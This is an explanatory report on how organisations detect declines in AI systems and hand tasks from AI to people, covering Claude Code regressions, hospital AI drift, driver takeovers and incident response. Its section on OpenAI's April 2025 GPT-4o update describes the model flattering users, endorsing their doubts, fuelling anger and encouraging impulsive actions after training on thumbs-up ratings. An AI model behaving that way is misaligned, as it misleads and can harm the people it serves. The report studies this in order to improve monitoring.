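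| Deleted old reasoning after an idle hour, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Told the model to keep its messages short | 16 April | 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Staff use Claude Code every day, but the problem was harder for them to notice because many had a version for testing new features rather than the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The faulty change had already passed reviews by people and software, as well as several kinds of automated test. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

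The instruction to be brief had gone through weeks of testing with no sign of harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Lowering the reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic knew from tests that it made the model slightly less intelligent, but wrongly judged that users would accept this in return for speed.

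The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the instructions. Any change that might reduce intelligence would be released gradually, after a waiting period.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic initially responded to complaints by implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open and pointed to its published review. Even so, users who expect to be blamed for a problem have less reason to report the next one.

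Some users had good evidence that Claude had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing code. The review does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes. Any organisation that keeps such records can compare its AI's earlier and later behaviour without waiting for the provider. This matters most where nobody reads the intermediate results, since a bad answer may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

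### Which lessons recurred

| Difficulty | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early complaints looked like normal variation | Yes | Yes |
| Overlapping faults gave users different symptoms | Yes | Yes |
| Tests did not reveal the fault | Yes | Yes, for two of the three changes |
| Engineers were not checking what users received | Tests did not run continuously on the live system | Staff often used other versions |
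| Privacy controls slowed the investigation | Yes | Anthropic does not mention it |

The first four difficulties came back in some form, although the second set of faults was in the product that surrounds the model rather than in the servers that run it, where the first set had been. In 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its servers were working properly, so the earlier promises may have improved monitoring there. But it had not applied the same lesson to Claude Code, where it still needed to test exactly what customers were using.

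The faults differ too much to show whether detection became faster. The routing fault lasted 30 days. Of the later faults, the lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the deletion bug 15 and the short-message instruction four.

### The update that users liked

Complaints can't reveal a decline that people enjoy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

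OpenAI's usual tests had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

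By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured thumbs-up ratings among other things, and the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes this signal helped to weaken the one that had kept sycophancy in check. If users reward flattery, their ratings can both make the model more sycophantic and improve its test results. The testers' opinion was vague, but it did not come from user ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on such qualitative evidence even when an A/B test is favourable.

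### How much weight to give a hunch

Companies rarely publish accounts of updates that made testers uneasy but turned out fine, so this case doesn't show that testers' unease should always decide the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would worry about 19 or 20, of which six would be faulty. Their unease would raise the chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%, but more than two thirds of their warnings would be false.

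Suppose also that the A/B test goes well for 90% of sound updates and 80% of faulty ones, because users like the fault. A good result then lowers the chance that the update is faulty only from 31% to 28%, and a company that releases it at that point is ignoring that risk.

The testers' hunch is enough to justify delaying the update for a few days, but not abandoning it. The testers can use the time to write down what bothers them and collect examples. Colleagues who don't know which version is which can then compare the old answers with the new. The company should record each hunch before anyone sees the figures, so that after a year or two it can replace the invented percentages with measured ones. Someone also needs the authority to delay a release.

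Ordinary users' hunches need more care, because their standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. The study used only models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among returning voters, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the increase.

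The data contain no text from the conversations, so harder questions could account for some of the rise, though Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, type and difficulty. Their remedy is useful whether or not the questions got harder. In 2024, people's choice of the better answer showed no trend, but they became less likely to judge either one acceptable. An organisation should therefore show staff today's answer and one saved last year, without labels, and ask which is better rather than whether today's answer is good.

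Investigating complaints can also uncover many small faults. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated weeks of complaints about Codex, its programming agent. The team found no single large cause, but it found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The software also reduced accuracy by repeatedly replacing long conversations with summaries.

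An investigation that finds no large fault may still have missed one. The developer johnzfitch's own timeline, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces another Codex fault to a version released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the cause in January 2026. That fault cannot explain the earliest complaints, because they date from around mid-September.

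### What complaints can reveal

A small fault is hard to find by counting complaints. The following example shows how hard, under four assumptions:

- Users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones.
- The 2% stays constant, and one complaint does not prompt another.
- A "rated answer" is one that a user has read and could have complained about.
- The team raises an alarm when complaints exceed 2% by three standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a measured rate, here √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n) for n rated answers.

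If users complain about 2% of sound answers and 20% of faulty ones, a fault affecting 0.8% of answers, as at the start of Anthropic's routing fault, raises the complaint rate by 0.144 percentage points, to 2.14%. An alarm set three standard errors above the normal rate needs about 85,000 rated answers to detect a rise that small, and even then chance would keep the rate below the alarm level about half the time. If 16% of answers are faulty, the complaint rate is 4.88%, and about 210 rated answers are enough. A fault 20 times as common needs about 1/400 as many answers because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the rise.

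Sorting complaints by server group can expose the small fault much sooner. Suppose the provider has 125 groups of servers, each handling 0.8% of requests, and every answer from one group is faulty. Users complain about 20% of that group's answers and 2% of the others'. In 50 rated answers from each group, the faulty group should draw about ten complaints and a healthy group about one. If the team investigates any group with six or more, it will catch the faulty one about 95% of the time.

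| What the team examines | Complaint rate | Rated answers needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, 0.8% faulty | 2.14% | About 85,000 | 85 days |
| All answers, 16% faulty | 4.88% | About 210 | 5 hours |
| Answers sorted by server group, one group faulty | 20% in that group | About 6,250, or 50 per group | 6 days |

With 125 comparisons, at least one healthy group would reach six complaints by chance in about 6% of checks, so the team should confirm any alarm with fresh answers. Each report should include the version, server, time and type of task, so that the team can sort complaints in different ways. If a new software version causes the fault and every server group runs it, the fault will show up clearly when complaints are sorted by version but not by server. During the Codex investigation, Tibo and colleagues changed the feedback command so that they could trace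 a complaint to the exact hardware behind it.

The assumption that ordinary complaints stay at 2% is the weakest of the four. On Chatbot Arena, harsh verdicts rose each month by about a tenth of their average level. If ordinary complaints did the same, they would rise from 2% to 2.14% in about three weeks without any fault. A team that waited 85 days for enough answers could not tell a small fault from rising expectations. Sorting by server group also avoids most of this problem, because users of all the groups become pickier together.

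### New scanners at the Mayo Clinic

A hospital's AI can get worse when the data it receives change, even if its software stays the same. The Mayo Clinic in the United States uses a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans so that specialists can turn them into three-dimensional models. Its developers had trained it on images from conventional scanners. When the clinic began to use a new type, the photon-counting scanner, the tool started to fail on some scans (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026).

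Staff could see each failure because they got no outline and had to draw one from scratch, which raised the median time per case from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of the failures, but each looked unique, and the engineers could not find a pattern. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%.

The engineers found the cause during the tool's annual review, when they sorted all the failures together and saw that most came from the new scanners. But the tool handled some scans from those machines well, so they sorted again by image size and slice thickness. The scanners often produced very large images with very thin slices, and these were the ones that failed. The software ran for more than an hour on some of them before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the work by hand. The team stopped sending such images to the tool and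 developed a new model for them. If the team had sorted the reports every month, it might have found the pattern well before the annual review.

This failure was unusually easy to notice because the tool produced nothing. At Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, a model went on producing plausible scores after laboratories changed the kit for a common blood test in March 2023. An automatic check on the model's inputs detected the shift in test results a few months later. Noori and colleagues report that the effect on patients' risk scores would have been small, with about 1% of patients having a score wrong by more than one percentage point after 18 months. No nurse could have seen that at the bedside, but the same change in a test with more influence on the scores could have mattered.

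Clinicians notice extra alarms more easily than missing ones. Clinicians in an intensive care unit in Bern reported that an AI warning system went off too often just after patients arrived, and the records confirmed it. They had not noticed that its risk scores fell as laboratory results got older. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the average score dropped from 0.18 with fresh results to 0.01 when the last result was over 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken the low score as a sign that the patient was doing well.

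Similarly, staff complaints led the University of Michigan to pause an AI's sepsis alerts in April 2020. Across 24 hospitals, daily alerts had risen by 43% in the weeks after their first Covid-19 cases while patient numbers fell by 35%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Alerts per patient had therefore more than doubled. Overworked staff might not have complained if the alerts had halved instead.

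### A procedure for catching a decline

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor AI in health care. The steps below combine complaints and incidents with other evidence, and suit an organisation that uses an AI supplied by someone else, such as the hospital with the head-scan tool.

1. *Keep a reference set.* While the AI is working well, collect perhaps 200 past cases with known answers, including rare and difficult ones, and save the AI's output for each. Run the set every night through the same version and connection that staff use. Report the results by type of case as well as overall, because *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients.
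2. *Watch what goes in and comes out.* Count cases, failures and alerts, and check whether the inputs still resemble last year's. At the Mayo Clinic, one tool's weekly count fell to zero after somebody changed the description of a type of scan, so the images no longer reached it. Keep a dated list of changes, including new scanners and test kits. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* advises particularly close monitoring after a hospital replaces its patient record system.
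3. *Make reporting easy.* A member of staff should be able to flag an answer with one click, which also records the version, time and type of case. Somebody should reply, even if only to say that the answer was correct.
4. *Have experts read a random sample.* *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for scans that an AI has passed as normal, since people report few of the faults in medical devices. A sample of 100 will contain no faulty answers about 45% of the time if 0.8% are faulty, but will almost certainly contain some if 16% are. Mixing in saved answers from last year, without labels, shows whether the AI or the experts' standards have changed.
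5. *Set the thresholds in advance.* *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate levels for a warning and a stop. The table gives one possible version.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One warning, such as a cluster of complaints, a drop on the reference set or an expert's written concern | Someone investigates within a day, sorting the cases by version, equipment and patient group |
| Two warnings from separate sources, or a fault that staff can reproduce | The person with authority over the system decides within an hour whether to restrict it, roll it back or pause it |
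| One error that could seriously harm someone and may be happening to others, or quality below the impact tolerance | Whoever is on duty pauses the AI first and investigates afterwards |

An expert's concern counts as a full warning in this scheme, so it always leads to an investigation but doesn't stop the service by itself. The two sources in the second row have to be independent. Ten complaints that follow one angry post online count as one warning, as do two tests that both depend on whether users liked the answer.

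The hospital should adjust the thresholds after a few months. If most investigations find nothing, staff will stop taking them seriously, but if there are never any false alarms, the thresholds are probably too high to catch a small fault. The hospital also needs people ready to act on the third row, because a pause leaves them with a list of patients that the AI may have been sorting wrongly for days.

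## Handing a task from the AI to a person

When the hospital pauses its scan-reading AI, a radiologist has to sort the list by hand, starting from whatever state the AI left it in. That takeover may take half an hour, while a driver taking over a moving car has to finish within seconds. Both takeovers involve roughly the same six steps, and people can lose time at each one.

1. *Alert.* Something tells the person that the AI needs them. An AI that fails silently gives no alert, so somebody has to notice. In the hospital's rehearsal, this took 14 of the 41 minutes.
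2. *Attention.* The person stops what they were doing. A driver puts down a phone, and a radiologist leaves another patient's scan half read. If most earlier alarms were false, people take longer to look up.
3. *Understanding.* They work out what is happening and what the AI has already done. The radiologist needs to know which of the 40 scans the AI had ranked, and whether to trust that ranking.
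4. *Choice.* They decide what to do. Much of the delay here comes from asking permission.
5. *Action.* They do it, if they have the password, the right permissions or their hands near the wheel.
6. *Confirmation.* They check that the action worked and that the AI has let go. Pilots do this aloud. One says "I have control" and the other confirms it, so that they never both fly the aircraft or both leave it to the other.

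People do not always follow this order. A startled driver may brake before understanding what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites research in which drivers took about the same time to get ready to steer in different situations, probably because much of that response is reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore poor evidence that the driver knows what is going on.

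### Approving, watching and answering on request

The person's job determines how many of these steps remain when trouble starts. "Human in the loop" can describe very different jobs, but Sharma and Pursiainen reserve the phrase for someone whose approval the AI needs before it acts, and say "on the loop" for someone who supervises and can interrupt. Waymo's remote assistants do a third job, getting involved only when a car sends a request. The table gives a rough judgement of what a person in each job can do in the time available.

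| Person's role | In seconds | In minutes | In hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each act | Refuse something obviously wrong | Check one important act properly | Examine a whole plan or a complicated change |
| Watches and may intervene | Brake or press stop, if they are paying attention | Find out what is wrong and take over | Little, without breaks or a colleague to relieve them |
| Called only on request | Very little, unless the AI has already made itself safe | Answer a question, direct a stopped car, call an ambulance | Send help, take over the work, change the rules |

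Having a person approve the AI's action first is the safest arrangement when there is time to wait. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it for steps such as restoring a service after a failure, where a mistake could cause serious harm. They would let the AI balance a power grid without approval, because it has to react within milliseconds. People still set its goals and limits beforehand.

A person who only watches can in principle act within a second or two, but the Tempe crash showed how dangerous it can be to rely on this when attention lapses. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which people worked with several simulated drones at different levels of independence. The two most independent settings reduced stress and workload and improved overall performance. However, when people could only veto the drones' decisions, they showed signs of complacency and had trouble catching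 the drones' mistakes.

Someone who waits for a call can do other work, but depends on the AI to recognise that it needs help. They also start with no knowledge of the situation, and the connection adds a delay. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, robotaxi companies reported average one-way delays of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and one reported a worst case of 0.5 seconds. A car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 metres in half a second, before the person has seen the problem. The delay hardly matters if the car has already stopped.

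A collision in Santa Monica shows what a remote assistant can realistically do. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. No assistant could have joined in time to brake, but the NTSB reports that one in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

### What more automation costs when it fails

Giving people less to do may leave them worse at taking over. Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage or reached a later one. A program that points out an abnormal heartbeat is at the first stage, while one that diagnoses the problem, chooses a drug and gives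 the dose covers all four.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking followed the degree of automation. A score of +1 means the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
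| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the other three results were significant. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is.

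The damage seemed greatest when automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In experiments where it did, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown averaged −0.90. This suggests letting the AI analyse while a person keeps choosing. But the average comes from only two experiments, both run by members of the same team, so it is a reason to test this design but not enough to make it a rule. The correlation is also based on ranks, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and in most of the 18 experiments the participants were students.

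In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness rose with automation, and they performed no worse during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier paper that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make it unreliable to predict one from experiments on the other.

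Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that guided crews through procedures kept working. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. Each condition also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that automation left them more out of touch.

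The strongest point is that helping people deal with a broken valve is different from leaving them to manage without help. But the nuclear result is still relevant to disruptions, since many of them leave the AI working while something else breaks, and more automation may help in those cases. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether their effect holds for professionals at real work. Until someone does, an organisation can find out for its own staff by rehearsing both failures of the AI and failures of other equipment.

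### How long drivers take

Researchers have timed takeovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the hazard's appearance if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average times for groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers were not in a hurry.

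Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
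| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The most encouraging result for anyone planning a rehearsal is that drivers who had taken over once before were one second faster the next time. But some of that gain probably came from drivers expecting another request, and would disappear after months of uneventful driving.

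Average response times are a poor basis for a safety limit. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions come from the unusually slow drivers, whose times an average hides. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, nearly always in a simulator. The studies measured how soon drivers acted rather than how well, so a driver who swerves into the next lane after two seconds counts as faster than one who checks the mirror first.

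Drivers need time to take over and then more time to complete the manoeuvre safely. Liang and colleagues call the extra time a buffer and the total the time budget. The studies they reviewed recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In ten of those studies, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, which left a buffer of 6.00 seconds. The buffer partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test, so six seconds is a rough guide at best. More time stops helping at some point, because drivers who see no danger may treat an early request as a false alarm.

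### Crews with an artificial pilot

In a hospital or control room, a takeover usually involves several people. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and colleagues studied crews of three who flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. The navigator planned the route, the pilot flew the aircraft and the photographer ran the camera, and each needed information from the others to do the job.

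*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, summarises three experiments. The first two compared all-human crews with crews whose pilot was an artificial agent. In the third, the researchers staged automation failures (such as a display losing its data), wrong behaviour by the pilot, and a simulated cyberattack during the missions. According to *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, the researchers told the two participants in each crew that the pilot was artificial and could communicate only in a limited way, but an experimenter played the part. This let the researchers stage the same failures for every crew.

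A crew's recovery is harder to measure than the moment a driver first brakes. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed two experiments of this kind. They scored each mission as a whole, how efficiently the crew dealt with each target, and whether the crew overcame each failure. They also measured when and how much the crew's messages and use of the controls changed after something went wrong. These changes were linked fairly consistently to how efficiently the crew dealt with targets, and less consistently to the mission score.

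Crews with an artificial pilot had more trouble adapting. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on this research, attributes much of this trouble to agents that do not anticipate what their teammates need, especially when something unexpected happens. A human pilot might mention a change of speed before the photographer asks, but the artificial one waited to be asked. Crews adjusted to this and became rigid themselves. The better crews kept a steady routine but could depart from it. In a series of ten missions, the best-performing crews varied who told what to whom more than the middling ones did. Crews in general also varied this more when they met a new kind of failure.

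The experiments suggest that if an AI normally passes information between two departments, the takeover procedure should tell staff that they can ring each other directly when it fails, and staff should practise doing so. But the results are correlations, and capable crews may simply have had more time to talk. The AI pilot's limited language also makes the experiments look dated, since today's models converse easily, though a model that talks well can still fail to tell the photographer something essential.

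### The school bus in Austin

A person who takes part in a decision can also make it worse. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still out.

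The car had already done the right thing when it asked the assistant. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not said what the assistant could see or how long they looked. A partial view is a plausible explanation for the wrong answer. Flashing lights can be dark at the moment someone glances at them, and four other cars passed the bus before the assistant answered, which may have made the road look open. But the assistant may also have had a clear view and simply made a mistake.

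Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence had contributed. Neither seems likely, because Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its American staff, and only its overseas assistants may work without a US licence. The office's stronger criticism is that all seven companies it questioned had assured it that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and this car did not. A car needs good evidence of its own to reject an answer, but it tends to ask for help when that evidence is weak.

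Both the assistant and the cars' software caused trouble. In December 2025, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The recall notice, quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and five human drivers did pass the same bus that morning. Regulators still opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

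A wrong "No" sends the car past children, which is far worse than the delay caused by a wrong "Yes". If assistants answer this question 1,000 times, the signals are active in 900 cases, and 1% of answers are wrong, they will wrongly clear nine cars. Having a second assistant confirm every "No" requires 108 more answers and reduces the number of cars wrongly cleared to about one in 10,000 questions. This works only if the two assistants judge independently, so the second should have a different camera angle or a few more seconds of video. Assistants also need a button for "I can't tell", which leaves the car where it is.

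### A time budget for one takeover

Unlike the car in the school bus case, a moving car often can't wait for an answer. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, which it will reach in eight seconds. The table compares a typical driver, who takes the average 2.7 seconds to act, with a slow one who has a phone in one hand. The division into steps and the slow driver's times are invented. The last step, changing lanes and checking that the car is under control, takes four seconds, the shortest buffer that met the safety target in one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe.

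| Step | Typical driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Attention | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Understanding | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Choice | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| First action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Completing and confirming | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Left over from 8 seconds | 1.3 | −1.5 |

A designer who tested only typical drivers would approve this system, even though the slow driver would hit the obstacle. A louder alert would not save the 1.5 seconds needed, because the slow driver loses only half a second in noticing the alert. Detecting the obstacle 40 metres earlier would give the slow driver just enough time.

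The car could also brake by itself. If it brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 78 metres to stop, so it can wait 4.9 seconds for the driver and still stop in time. The typical driver has taken over by then, but the slow one has not, so the car should start braking at 4.9 seconds if the driver has not taken over. If it braked at half that rate, it could wait only 1.75 seconds, which is too short even for the typical driver.

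The same comparison applies to other systems. Designers should find the last moment at which the machine can still make itself safe without help, then ask whether a slow but competent person would have taken over by then. If not, the machine should act first and hand over afterwards, when the person has time to understand the situation. For example, a trading program that is losing money every second should stop placing orders before it calls anyone. An AI agent about to delete a customer's data can wait for approval, overnight if necessary.

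### When stopping is the danger

All of this assumes the machine has a safe state to reach. For example, a car that stops in its lane on a fast road may avoid an obstacle but be hit from behind.

A stationary car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. About seven weeks after the school bus incident, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. The car was safe by its own measure because it was not about to hit anything. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The remote staff had not moved the car, but the officer could see the ambulance and reach the steering wheel.

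Designers therefore have to choose the safe state for each situation, with the people around the machine in mind. For a robotaxi in front of an ambulance, that may mean moving onto an empty pavement at walking pace. An aircraft has to keep flying. If an AI that adjusts a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure fails, it should not stop the pump. Holding the last dose and sounding an alarm is usually safer, but only until the patient's condition changes, so a nurse has to be close enough to take over within minutes.

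## Running the response and learning from it

A nurse who takes over a drug pump from a failed AI can protect the patient for a few hours, but somebody still has to repair the AI, tell the wards what is happening and later find out why it failed. Several people usually share this work, and they get in each other's way unless one of them is in charge.

### Command, repair and communication

In the 1970s, fire services in California developed a common command system after wildfires in which crews from different agencies had struggled to work together. Software companies later adapted it. In Google's version, described in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), an incident commander decides who does what, a technical team makes all the changes to the system, and a third person keeps everyone else informed. The commander leaves the repair to others because someone absorbed in an error message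 soon loses track of everything else. In a small organisation, the commander can also handle communication.

Organisations have to publish updates where people can still read them during an outage. When Microsoft's login service failed in September 2020, many customers could not read the company's updates because the page carrying them required a login, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*.

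The team also needs a shared written log. Each entry gives the time, what someone saw or did, and what they expected to happen next. People tend to skip the last item, but it is very useful. If an engineer has written "the restart should clear the queue in five minutes" and the queue hasn't cleared after ten, everyone can see that the theory was wrong.

Some incidents last longer than one person can work on them, so command has to be handed over. Google requires the outgoing commander to tell the next one explicitly that they are now in command, and to stay on the call until the new commander confirms it. A written summary should cover what the team has tried, which theories are still open and what it has promised to whom. There is some evidence from hospitals that careful handovers reduce errors. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer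 and colleagues taught junior doctors at nine hospitals a standard way to hand over patients, and medical errors fell by 23%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the programme, so other improvements may account for part of the fall.

### When the faulty part is a model

An engineer who repairs ordinary software usually starts by making the fault happen again. This may not work with an AI model, because its answers vary. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, ten attempts will miss it 82% of the time, and the engineer needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Staff should therefore save the exact request, the model version, the settings and any documents the model retrieved, not just a screenshot of the bad answer.

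Going back to an earlier version can also be difficult. Suppose version 5 of the hospital's scan reader misses bleeds in children. Version 4 doesn't miss them, but the hospital replaced it because it fails on images from the new scanner. Rolling back completely would fix the first fault but bring back the second. The provider may also have withdrawn the old version, or an agent may have stored notes that the old version can't read.

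The AI system that fails may be one of the tools responders use to make repairs. A team that normally debugs its software with Claude had to work without it for part of 3 September. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in October 2021, when a network failure also disabled many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate it. Responders need instructions, contact numbers and a means of access that do not depend on the system they are repairing.

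### Choosing how to restore the service

The usual order is to contain the harm, restore the service, verify that it works and then explain what happened. The explanation comes last because customers can wait longer for it than for the service, though people are often tempted to start there because a fault is interesting and managers ask about it. A study of 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) by Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues, found that about 40% came from faults in code or settings. But engineers ended the disruption in nearly 80% of all the incidents without fixing the code or settings, for example by rolling back or sending traffic elsewhere.

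| Option | When it suits | What to find out first | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The fault began soon after a change | Which repairs and security fixes the old version lacks | An old fault returns |
| Narrow the service | The fault affects a recognisable group of cases | Whether staff can handle those cases | The group is larger than it looked |
| Fix it live | The cause is clear and the repair small, or no old version is usable | How to test the repair and undo it | The repair adds a second fault |

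The hospital would probably do best to keep using version 5 for adults' scans and have radiologists sort the children's by hand while the team tests a proper repair. If the team cannot tell which patients the fault affects, it should stop using the AI altogether until it can.

A live fix needs a deadline, because engineers who are close to an answer nearly always want another half hour. The commander might allow one hour, after which the team rolls back, however much progress it has made on the fix. Verifying the repair takes as much care as diagnosing the fault. If the fault used to appear in 2% of answers, ten good answers after the repair are almost no evidence that it worked.

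### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

An outage at Microsoft shows how long recovery can take when rollback is not available. In July 2026 the company began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which pass customers' requests to services such as email. The fix contained a bug that made servers seize up under certain heavy loads. Microsoft released it gradually and saw no trouble for more than three months, according to *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* by Information Age, which obtained the company's preliminary report. Microsoft's load tests had used older, weaker machines that were less prone to the bug.

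Two fairly ordinary events then exposed it. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, and Teams had switched its traffic to the same gateway as email. When servers began to fail at the busiest time of the American day, automatic systems sent their users to the remaining servers, which then failed too. If the total load stays the same, losing 14% of servers makes each of the others carry 16% more than usual, and losing 80% makes each carry five times its usual load.

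The times below come from the preliminary report and from accounts of the later one in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*.

| Time since the first alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | More than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding |
| 3 hours | Engineers realised that servers were missing, and that total traffic was normal |
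| 5 hours 40 minutes | Restarts and attempts to bypass the faulty parts had not worked |
| 8 hours 10 minutes | Engineers found that competing processes were blocking connections |
| 15 hours | The first group of servers ran without the July change |
| 23 hours 50 minutes | The active disruption ended |

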